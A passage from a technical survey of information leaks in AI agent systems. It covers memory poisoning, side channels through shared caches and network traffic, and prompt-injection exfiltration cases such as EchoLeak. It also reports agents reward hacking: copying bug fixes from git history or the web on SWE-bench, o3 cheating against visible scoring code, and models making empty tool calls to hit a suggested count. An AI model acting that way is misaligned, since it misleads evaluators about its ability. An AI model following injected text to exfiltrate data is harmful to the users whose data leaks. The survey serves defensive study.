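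EHRAgent's saved code caused a similar problem. In both cases the information had moved into a form that the cleaning step did not recognise. Deleting a note has the same problem, because it does not remove what the agent has already derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learn new procedures from old ones, in which removing the harmful procedures restored little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial agents in about 3,800 conversations, and all five still leaked some information after their memory was completely deleted.

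A system can record which sources went into each summary and delete the summary when any of those sources is deleted. How much other information is lost depends on how much each summary covers. Lin and colleagues report results for LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues that works this way. When each summary covered a whole session, deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the derived memories, and the score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each summary covered only four turns, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Short summaries take up more room but stay closer to their sources. Some designs also attach labels that persist between queries, so that a restriction stays with the information after the original conversation is gone.

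### Planted memories

An attacker can exploit the same loss of provenance by getting an agent to save a harmful note, which then affects sessions the attacker takes no part in. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 66 such attacks. Some targeted the agent's long-term memory and others its list of scheduled tasks.

The models differed most in how often they saved the harmful entry. The rate ranged from 8% (GPT-5.4) to 67% (Qwen3-235B) for long-term memory, and from 3% to 93% for scheduled tasks. Once the entry was saved, most of the models usually acted on it, and the effect did not measurably fade over five later sessions. Qwen3 acted on a planted memory in 44% of all tests in the first later session and 42% in the fifth. Each session started with the same files, and no ordinary work took place between sessions, so the tests do not show whether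 the effect would fade over months of normal use.

The three defences in the study mainly affected whether the agent saved the entry. A general warning about stored information reduced the rate for long-term memory from 22% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 25% to 3% for GLM-5, but the rate rose from 67% to 83% for Qwen3. Agents with permission to review and correct their own memory never changed an entry. Marking the stored text as untrusted rarely changed what agents later did with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that warnings in the prompt are not enough and that the surrounding software must control what enters memory and what stored text can trigger.

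### Separate stores or shared experience

Giving each user a separate store closes several of these paths. Daniel's definition of "last year" would not affect other users, and a search on Ruth's behalf could not return Leila's password. Separation can also help within one user's memory. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports an experiment that sorted a user's memories into subject areas without changing their content. With fixed areas, six of seven models leaked less from one part of the user's life into another, and with areas that adapted to the material, all seven did.

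The drawback of separate memories is that each user's agent has to learn everything for itself. If Leila's assistant has worked out how to file an expense claim on a difficult website, Daniel's assistant gains nothing from it. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that tries to let agents share what they learn by putting general procedures in a common store and each user's preferences in a private one. A shared procedure can specify which preference to look up, and the agent then retrieves it from the current user's private store.

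The table compares several arrangements on web browsing (Mind2Web), personal services such as deliveries and travel (VitaBench 2.0), and programming over many sessions (MemoryCode). Scores are out of 100 and averaged over four models.

| What the agent could use | Web browsing | Personal services | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | 36.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| The user's own preferences | Not tested | 22.0 | 64.6 |
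| The user's own preferences and procedures | 43.3 (procedures only) | 22.4 | 67.3 |
| The same, plus other users' procedures | 46.5 (procedures only) | 24.2 | 68.6 |
| The same, plus other users' preferences | Not tested | 22.8 | 64.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the user's own memory, which is preserved when each user has a separate store. Other users' procedures added one to three points on average. The gain was largest in web browsing, where the test withheld the user's own experience of the website. Hu and colleagues likewise found that sharing helps most when the user has little relevant experience. Adding other users' preferences, marked as hints from someone else, made the average results worse than sharing procedures alone. These scores measure task performance and do not count private facts that passed between users.

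A company therefore loses little by keeping personal information separate, and may gain something by sharing methods. The hospital agent could share a procedure for checking which period a user means by "last year", which is ambiguous, while keeping each user's definition private. But a language model has to decide which part of an experience is a general method and which part belongs to one person. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a model making a similar judgment removed the respiration preference from the question but left it in the saved code.

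## Scores, test answers and status flags that agents can read

Storage that agents share may also hold information meant for whoever supervises them. A coding agent often works in the same file system as the program that will grade it, and a state object can contain a scheduler's counters as well as the task. If an agent acts on this information, the supervisor may draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

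| Information | Intended reader | Decision it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and hidden tests | The grader | How capable the agent is, since it may copy a solution instead of working one out |
| Scores, verdicts and scoring code | The evaluator or trainer | What the agent works towards: doing the task or satisfying the grader |
| Operating data, such as budgets, retry counts and approval flags | The scheduler or supervisor | How long the agent works, and whether it goes ahead with an action |

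CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls improper access to an answer "solution contamination". It uses the term "grader gaming" for exploiting a gap in automated scoring without doing the intended task.

### Fixes in a project's history

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks in which agents fix bugs in real software. The agent receives a description of a bug and a copy of the project from just before its developers fixed the bug. A grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. In many copies, the Git history, which records the project's successive versions, continued past that point and contained the fix.

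Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the test environments restored the old version of the files and were meant to expose only the history up to that point. But restoring old files does not delete later records, so an agent that looks through the history to understand a bug may find the answer there.

In December 2025, CAISI reported that users of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark, had recently discovered agents doing this. The SWE-bench team has since removed the later history, according to Jain's article for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. But copies that evaluators had already downloaded, including Cursor's, still contained it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) documents a run on SWE-bench Verified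 in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the later fix and reproduced it, including the explanatory comments.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in SWE-bench Multilingual. The software that prepared the test cleaned the history of Python projects, but for projects in other languages it removed the link to the online repository and left the local history intact. After the researchers removed the later records, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points.

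Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version with 731 tasks. They compared the public environments with otherwise identical copies that lacked the later history, and blocked internet access in both. In the main comparison of 13 models, Opus 4.6's score fell the most, by 6.9 points, while ten models' scores changed by 1.1 points or less. They report 6.9 points as the maximum effect, but their separate results for Qwen3-Coder Next show a drop of 14.4 points.

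The leak also changed which model scored higher. Opus 4.6 beat the older Opus 4.5 in the public environments (57.5% against 54.6%) but scored lower with clean histories (50.6% against 53.7%).

Gupta and colleagues counted a run as affected if it succeeded and the agent had opened the exact change that fixed the bug. They found this in 4.7% of tasks for Opus 4.6 and 5.3% for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds, because an agent can also learn the fix from neighbouring changes or their descriptions.

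Jain used a second model to review 731 runs by Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without showing it which runs had succeeded. According to this review, the agent took the fix from the public web in 57% of runs and from the project's history in 9%. Jain then blocked both sources and reran the tests.

| Test and model | Study | Routes closed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
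| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 | Gupta and colleagues | History | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 | Gupta and colleagues | History | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3-Coder Next | Gupta and colleagues | History | 57.8% | 43.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | Jain | History and web | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | Jain | History and web | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | Jain | History and web | 91.2% | 82.0% |

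The number of runs affected by a leak can be much larger than its effect on the score. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, or about 400 tasks. With both routes closed, it solved only about 100 fewer tasks, so it could probably have fixed most of those bugs without the leak.

The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. Jain found a gap of less than one point for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with the 6.9 points that Gupta and colleagues measured. Jain notes that the gaps vary with the prompt, and that the model tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told it to work without stopping.

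A leak does more lasting damage in training than in testing. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains coding agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In a run without protection, the share of attempts in which the agent looked at later history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Looking raised the average reward by 0.30, on a scale where a correct fix earns 1. An evaluator can close the leak and repeat a test, but Liu and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to look up answers needs retraining.

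### Closing the routes

Most repairs give the agent a history that ends before the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes an environment without later records or network access. Jain's stricter set-up gives the agent a new history with a single entry and restores the original only for scoring. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it does the same and also blocks the main addresses of the code-hosting site GitHub. CAIS warns that the official copies in the registry it used may still have the leak.

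A clean-up can also fail without stopping the run. Liu and colleagues once trained for 240 steps before noticing that the clean-up was missing. Their program now checks that no references to later versions remain, rather than that the clean-up command finished.

Blocking the network makes some tasks impossible to grade. The tests for nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need internet access, so Liu and colleagues excluded those tasks.

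### Answers on the web

Researchers publish test questions and answers so that others can compare models on the same material. A search agent can then find them while it works, and an evaluator cannot remove them from the web as they could from a folder. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on six medical tests, mainly with the agent Tongyi Deep Research.

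The agent retrieved pages containing both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions in MedMCQA, an older test that many websites reproduce, and for 23 of 2,450 in MedXpertQA. It answered 87.3% of all MedMCQA questions correctly, compared with 97.5% in the largest group of questions with a leaked answer. Leakage also varied between agents on the MedQA test, where Tongyi retrieved answers for about 3% of questions and Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

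Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no search returned a suspicious address (20.8%). But the two sets may differ in difficulty, and the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three questions, which could account for at most two of the four points.

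CAISI found fewer cases in its own logs. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, agents succeeded by finding a solution online in at least 0.3% of logs. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% of logs. These models are older than the ones Jain tested.

An environment can also reveal that an answer exists without containing it. In one of Jain's cases, the container held a program version built after the developers had fixed the bug. The agent could not reproduce the bug, inferred that a fix existed and searched for it. This was an implicit flow, because the program's version changed the agent's next action without revealing the fix.

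Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, private questions and published search records that auditors can inspect. CAISI suggests that test developers could share solution files only on request.

### Visible scores and scoring code

An agent that cannot find the answer to a task may still be able to see how its work will be scored. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which it could see the entire scoring function, it tried to cheat in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

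METR suggests that the visible scoring function was easier to bypass and drew the model's attention to bypassing it. It adds that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and used different agent software. METR also detected cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. On HCAST, it used another model to flag suspicious runs for human review. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of visibility.

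Some of METR's tasks left the scoring code, and in one case the reference answer, where the agent's program could access them, even though METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents to make them resistant to cheating. METR knows of only one person who cheated in a similar way to the agents. It excludes the successful cheating attempts it detects from its reported capability results. On the task where METR tried instructing o3 not to cheat, the instruction had almost no effect.

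Verdicts can also reach a model through training, even if they never appear in its context window. If developers reduce the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor's reports to repair the scoring function instead.

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard, which is to copy hidden tests into the environment only right before grading. It cites an audit of five public sets of command-line tasks, which found that an agent could earn a high score on more than 15% of the tasks without doing the work.

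### Budgets, retries and approval flags

Operating data helps a scheduler manage a run, and an agent may need some of it to plan its work, but an agent can treat a number meant as guidance as a target. Gupta and colleagues suggested a number of tool calls to their agents, such as 50 or more, to encourage them to check their assumptions. This worked for Claude models, but Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number. For those two, the researchers replaced the suggested number with a general instruction to use tools as much as possible.

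Time and memory limits can also distort the evaluator's decision. In Terminal-Bench 2, which is a set of command-line tasks, delays from slow servers and retries count towards the agent's time limit, so a low score may reflect a slow server as well as a weak agent. Gupta and colleagues found that removing both limits raised success rates by about 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time.

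During training, a budget can affect an agent's behaviour through the reward. Liu and colleagues note that if the trainer deducts reward in proportion to the budget used, an agent that quits after two turns can earn more than one that works honestly for a hundred turns and fails. Their system gives −1 for a malformed or cut-off attempt and 0 for a genuine attempt that runs out of time. Their main run had no such deduction, so this is an argument about incentives rather than a measured effect.

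An approval flag records a person's decision, so it needs stricter protection. Suppose the office assistant's state object has a field that shows whether Ruth has approved an email to a recruitment agency. The mail agent has to read the field to know whether it may send the email. If any agent can also write to it, a worker's mistaken report that the draft is ready could end up recorded as an approval Ruth never gave. The program that sends the email should check a record that only Ruth can change, and the approval should apply only to the draft she saw.

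### Feedback and judgement

Hiding every test result would make agents worse at their work, because a coding agent corrects its code by running it and reading the errors. The software that Gupta and colleagues built therefore returns the output and error text of every command, and shows what changed after each successful edit. The agent may freely use this feedback to correct its work. Such feedback differs from evidence for judgement, which somebody else uses to decide whether the work is good enough.

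The same test can give an agent feedback or give a grader evidence that the work is correct. But if an agent keeps revising its work until a particular test passes, the pass is weaker evidence that the rest of the work is correct. The usual solution is to let the agent run the project's existing tests and write its own, and to keep separate tests for the grader.

This works only if the hidden tests measure what the task asks for. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 training tasks and found errors in both directions. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a plausible but wrong fix earned full reward. In one of these, an agent had to add folder support to a documentation tool. The wrong fix handled only two standard file types and ignored the user's settings, but it passed the original tests. The researchers' software added four tests, including one with a custom file type, and the fix failed the new set.

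In another 1,233 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned, so the agent had too little information. Liu and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to include that behaviour, which an agent needs to know even though it does not need to see the tests.

When a model writes a malformed tool call, the surrounding software often returns a hint and lets the model continue. If the run then succeeds during training, the model is also rewarded for the malformed call. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks under a recipe that allowed this. A stricter recipe that ended such runs without reward lasted until the 42nd pass, and a third that also checked the model's raw output did not collapse. The stricter recipes changed other rules too, so the hints may not explain the whole difference.

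Even a well-hidden test provides only part of the evidence. METR (2026) had project maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench's automated grader, and found that many were not good enough to merge. Evaluators can also review how the agent reached its result. CAISI gives its reviewing models the score and the intended solution, which can help them recognise a copied answer. Jain's auditing model did not see the score, so a pass could not influence its verdict.

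Whether access counts as a leak depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A developer at work would sensibly look for an existing fix before writing a new one. Jain argues that broad access can be part of a test of how well agents use a real codebase, but that it makes the score misleading if readers take it as a measure of how well agents fix bugs independently.

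## Leaks through caches, timing and hidden model state

An auditor can search messages, notes and files for private facts. But information also leaves an agent in forms that contain no readable text, such as the time a reply takes or the order in which the agent contacts websites.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how someone can run another person's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. The program could save the data in a file, send it in a message or encode it in the bill for its use. It could also vary how hard it works the computer, so that another program could read a signal in the machine's changing speed. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert, meaning "not intended for information transfer at all".

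A side channel lets an observer infer information from by-products of ordinary work, without anyone intending to send it. A covert channel is one that a sender uses on purpose. Most of the leaks below are side channels, but an agent under an attacker's influence could also signal deliberately. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists the channels that remain after it blocks direct transfers: the interval between calls, output length, whether the agent makes a call at all, and its choice among several acceptable wordings or orderings. A free choice among *n* options can carry log₂ *n* bits, so choosing among eight equally good orderings of a summary can carry three bits each time.

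Lampson's remedy was to let the person running the program determine everything it sends through such channels, even if the system has to slow the program down to comply. Where that is impractical, the system can limit how much the channel carries. *AgenticOS* takes this second approach, using fixed time windows for requests, fixed output sizes, templates and rate limits. Explicit secrecy is a security guarantee that covers only copied data, so it does not close any of these channels.

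### Prompt caches

Before a language model writes its first word, it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in the prompt. A server can store these in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them for any later request that begins with exactly the same text. This especially helps agents, since they resend the earlier conversation at each step. But if customers share one cache, one of them can tell from an unusually fast reply that somebody else recently sent the same opening text.

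Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. For each test they collected 250 response times for prompts whose opening they had just sent, and 250 for new random prompts. Without caching, both sets should have the same distribution. They compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

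*D* = maxₜ [*F*ₕᵢₜ(*t*) − *F*ₘᵢₛₛ(*t*)]

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of replies that have begun by time *t*. Gu and colleagues counted caching as detected only if chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because an embedding model shared its cache this way, but its chat model shared a cache only within each organisation, as its documentation stated. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

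Gu and colleagues could not recover other people's prompts word by word, so an attacker has to guess the text first. Detection was also no better than chance when the prompt or the shared opening was short.

Providers now usually separate caches by account or organisation, but an account may serve many people. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts when calling them directly, but did find it through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests under its own account. Groq reports how many tokens came from the cache, and this count showed a hit in every test between two customers, so an observer could detect sharing without measuring response times. With Fireworks, the sign of sharing was a measurably faster reply. OpenAI's replies showed hits in only 4.8% of tests, below Fahey's threshold for detection,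 although hits on random text are hard to explain without sharing. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys. An office assistant that serves Ruth, Daniel and Leila through one company account has the same weakness as the gateway.

Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could delay cache hits so that they look like misses. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show why this is not enough. When a request skips cached work, every request queued behind it starts sooner. On an idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, so an attacker can learn about the hit from requests that never touched the cached text. Sun and Xiao measure this by the attacker's advantage:

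Pr(answers "cached" | cached) − Pr(answers "cached" | not cached)

Advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. On one server that replayed real traffic at up to half its capacity, a single test reached an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. With four servers taking requests in rotation, it reached only 0.02 to 0.11 for 1,024-token texts. Even when the advantage is high, a positive result may be weak evidence that a rare text is cached. If one candidate in 1,000 were cached, Sun and Xiao's error rates would guarantee only that at least 14% of positive results were correct.

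An attacker guesses more accurately from a short list of candidates. In one test, a program looked up passages from Wikipedia to answer a user's questions. In 85% to 97% of cases, an attacker who knew when the user asked a question could tell which of four passages the program had retrieved first. The retrieved passage can reveal the subject of a private question.

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit on any defence that keeps sharing the cache. If no observer within the provider's rate limits can gain an advantage above ε, and *k* other accounts use a text, then a customer's average benefit from their cached copies is at most

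*R* × *k* × ε

where *R* is the range of whatever the customer cares about, such as response time. With ε = 0.01, one other account and response times between 0 and 2 seconds, the customer saves at most 20 milliseconds on average. With ε = 0, the customer saves nothing, because any visible gain in speed is also a signal. The provider can still save computing power.

Random delays also hurt performance. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, 9 to 16 times the timing difference they were hiding. *Mirage* (2026) proposes blurring the timing only when requests look like probing, but this may come too late if one test is enough.

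Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group that should be isolated, with the application identifying these groups to the provider. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of the benefit of caching because different users rarely send the same long opening. This is less true of agents, whose requests often begin with identical instructions and tool descriptions. An operator could share the cache for that standard opening and separate everything after it, which would reveal only that somebody had used the assistant.

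### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores finished answers. It converts a new question *q* into an embedding *e*(*q*), compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions, and returns the stored answer to the closest one if

maxᵢ sim(*e*(*q*), *e*(*qᵢ*)) ≥ τ

where sim measures similarity and τ is a threshold. The default threshold in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, is 0.8, according to *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024). The attraction is cost: *InputSnatch* (2024) cites research in which up to 31% of calls to language models were redundant.

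A cache that matches questions by similarity can return another person's answer. Suppose Daniel asks the office assistant how many days of leave he has left, and Leila then asks the same question in the same words. No similarity threshold can separate identical questions, so a cache shared by the whole staff returns Daniel's number to Leila. The personnel database would have denied her access to Daniel's record, but the assistant never queries it. The cache can also return the result of a different task. A request to book a room for Wednesday may be so similar to an earlier one for Tuesday that the cache returns "The room is booked" even though no tool has run for the new request.

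Attackers can also use response times to learn what others have asked. *InputSnatch* demonstrates this for a legal advice service, where timing revealed the subject of other clients' questions. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* examined healthcare requests that differed in the patient's name and condition. Similarity scores clearly separated requests with matching private details from the rest, so a cache hit could reveal who had which illness.

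*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) compares ways to catch answers that an attacker has planted in a semantic cache, including a language model that judges whether a stored answer fits. A judge given only the question and the answer would not help Leila, because Daniel's number looks like a good reply. The cache needs to record who asked each question and should share only answers that are the same for everyone, such as the office's opening hours.

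### Key-value caches passed between agents

Some experimental systems pass a KV cache from one agent to another instead of a message. Normally the receiving agent processes the sender's text from the beginning. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that if both agents run the same model, the receiver can load the sender's keys and values and continue from there. This resembles a full-history hand-off, since the cache reflects everything the sender has read, but a developer cannot use a text filter to remove Leila's salary from it.

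*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tests whether the receiver can trust such a cache. Several specialist agents each held part of the evidence for a question. Each wrote a short visible statement and passed its KV cache to a coordinator, which answered the question. The researchers corrupted one specialist's cache but left its statement plausible. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 65 questions.

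| What the coordinator received | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text only | 23.1% |
| KV caches | 33.8% |
| KV caches, one with random values in part of it | 0% |
| The same, after a check of the visible statements | 15.4% |
| The same, after a check for abnormally large values | 33.8% |
| KV caches, one altered to pass the check for large values | 7.7% |

KV caches beat text by seven questions out of 65, which could be chance. The benefit is much clearer on HotPotQA, whose questions require several facts. KV caches raised the score there from 24.4% to 45.0% on 7,405 questions. On the 65-question set, the caches averaged 279 megabytes per question, whereas the text version transferred no caches.

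Checking the statements failed because the damage was elsewhere, and checking the numbers worked only until the attacker, with full access to the model, kept them within the normal range. Brito and Baquero therefore added a cryptographic seal, which lets the coordinator detect any change made after the specialist sent its cache. In testing, the seal check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Most of this test used stored descriptions of the caches, but separate tests on actual data also caught changes to single values. The seal does not protect against a dishonest specialist, which can seal a corrupted cache itself.

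These experiments measured integrity, whereas *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested confidentiality by training a decoder to reconstruct agents' private inputs from the caches they shared. With Qwen3-4B, the decoder succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. Training agents to keep private facts out of their written output reduced the rate only to 75% to 85%.

LCGuard transforms each cache before sending it. Training works as a contest in which the decoder, with parameters ψ, tries to lower its reconstruction error *L*ᵣₑ꜀, while the transformation, with parameters φ, tries to raise that error and still do the task:

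min_φ max_ψ [*L*ₜₐₛₖ − β *L*ᵣₑ꜀]

The weight β sets how much privacy counts relative to the task. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign, which would reward the transformation for leaking, but the paper's description matches the version here.) The decoder's success fell to 22–26%, and a score for the agents' helpfulness fell from 0.74–0.78 to 0.68–0.71. A success rate near one in four is still too high when the data is a password or a diagnosis. The paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B are less reliable, because the attack and helpfulness scores on one benchmark match those on another to three decimal places.

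### What an outside observer can infer

Encryption hides the content of a reply but not its size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation for the usual encryption of web traffic:

size(encrypted text) = size(original text) + *C*

where *C* is a small constant. Chatbots often send a reply a few words at a time, so anyone who can watch the network sees a sequence of sizes that depends on the words. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues that reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53% from such sequences. Major providers have since begun to group tokens and pad their messages, according to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025).

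McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, among 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they project that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned it. The sample is too small to support this projection. A classifier that raised a false alarm on one in 4,000 unrelated questions could still raise none in 11,716, and at that rate most of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms. The classifiers did separate the topic from the other questions very well. Padding, grouping tokens and sending dummy packets each weakened the attack but did not prevent it.

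Agents produce more traffic than chatbots, and its pattern depends on the task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier that saw only encrypted traffic identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Without information about sizes, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, so padding alone would not hide the task. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 67% to 78%. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples of all ten kinds, and many of the kinds came from different benchmarks, so it may partly have recognised each benchmark's format. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the agents' routing differed from that in the examples.

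The choice of outside tools can reveal even more. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that run on the user's own computer and search the web. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 websites for one question. An internet provider cannot read the pages but can often see which sites the agent visits and when. If Leila's assistant contacts a clinic, a patients' forum and then a page about sick pay, the list reveals much of her question through an implicit flow.

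By the researchers' own measure, another language model recovered over 73% of the content of users' prompts from these lists. It also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits over several sessions, though the users were invented personas. Decoy searches and a preference for general-purpose sites reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average. The researchers assume the user has no virtual private network (VPN). A VPN would hide the sites from the internet provider, but the VPN operator could see them.

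### Capacity, access and cost

| Channel | What it can carry | What the observer needs | What closing it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-cache timing | About one yes-or-no answer per test | An account that shares the cache, and a guess at the text | Separate caches, so less reuse |
| Semantic cache | An entire stored answer | A similar question | Separate entries for each user, so fewer stored answers to reuse |
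| KV cache passed between agents | Much of what the sender has read | Control of the receiving agent, or access to stored or transmitted caches | A return to text, which lowers accuracy on some tasks |
| Size and timing of encrypted traffic | The topic or kind of task, and sometimes the wording | A view of the network and examples to learn from | Padding and delay, which close it only partly |
| Order of outside calls | The subject of a request, and personal traits over time | A view of the sites the agent contacts | Decoys or fewer sources, which close it only partly |
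| Deliberate signals by the agent | A few bits per choice | Influence over the agent and a view of what it does | Fixed times, sizes and templates, so less speed and flexibility |

For the office assistant, a shared semantic cache is the most urgent risk, since a colleague can receive private information just by asking an ordinary question. It is also among the easiest to fix. Timing attacks on the prompt cache take more skill and reveal less, but separate caches prevent them as well. The company has the least control over network traffic, because the assistant has to contact outside services to do its work.

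## Leaks found in deployed products

Most of the leaks described so far came from experiments, but security researchers have also found leaks in products that companies already use. The table lists eight cases. In the first five, an outsider planted text that the agent treated as instructions. The next two were ordinary software faults. In the last, a coding assistant exposed passwords without any attacker being involved.

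| Case | Cause | Source | Boundary that failed | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Injected text | A stranger's email | Outside text could steer the use of internal files | An image address that the app loaded automatically |
| GitHub's MCP server (2025) | Injected text | A public bug report | One agent could read both public and private projects | A public proposal to change some code |
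| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce (2026) | Injected text | A public web form | The agent treated a customer record as instructions | A look-up of an internet address |
| Atlassian Rovo | Injected text | An uploaded file | Switching off web search left the page-opening tool on | An outside website's log |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | Injected text | A stranger's email | The same as in EchoLeak | An image address, a generated file or a running program |
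| Claude for Chrome (2026) | Software fault | Another browser extension | The assistant did not check that a click came from the user | A task that reads mail, documents or the calendar |
| GitHub's MCP server, lockdown mode (2026) | Software fault | The first user's credentials | All users shared one cache | Other users' queries |
| A coding assistant (2026) | No attacker | Passwords in a computer's settings | Nothing limited the assistant to the settings it needed | The assistant's context window |

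In each injected-text leak, an outsider's text flows in and changes what the agent does, and private data then flows out. For these cases, the table gives the source of the text and the sink of the private data.

Researchers demonstrated all five leaks, and none of the evidence comes from a known theft. Most of the researchers work for security vendors and look mainly for injected text, so the table does not show which cause is most common.

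### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker uses the untrusted content to reach the model and the external communication to get the private data out.

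A single tool can supply all three conditions for a leak. The office assistant's mailbox holds private emails, accepts messages from strangers and can send replies. Ways for data to leave are also easy to overlook, because a tool that loads an image or offers the user a link can send data out in the web address.

Willison lists 17 reports of such attacks on commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But vendors cannot protect people who combine tools from different companies, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

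Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each email had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

### Injected text

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's mail and files. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found that a stranger's email could make Copilot put private data in the address of an image. The app displaying Copilot's answer then loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out.

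*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of sites the app could contact. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request. Copilot could not send email, so a developer who looked only at its tools might have concluded that it had no way to send data out.

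Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to open the email or follow a link. The victim still has to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the EchoLeak failure an "LLM Scope Violation". It broke an integrity boundary when a stranger's text steered the assistant, and then broke a confidentiality boundary. The scope failures in shared memory are different because they involve a valid rule applied in the wrong place.

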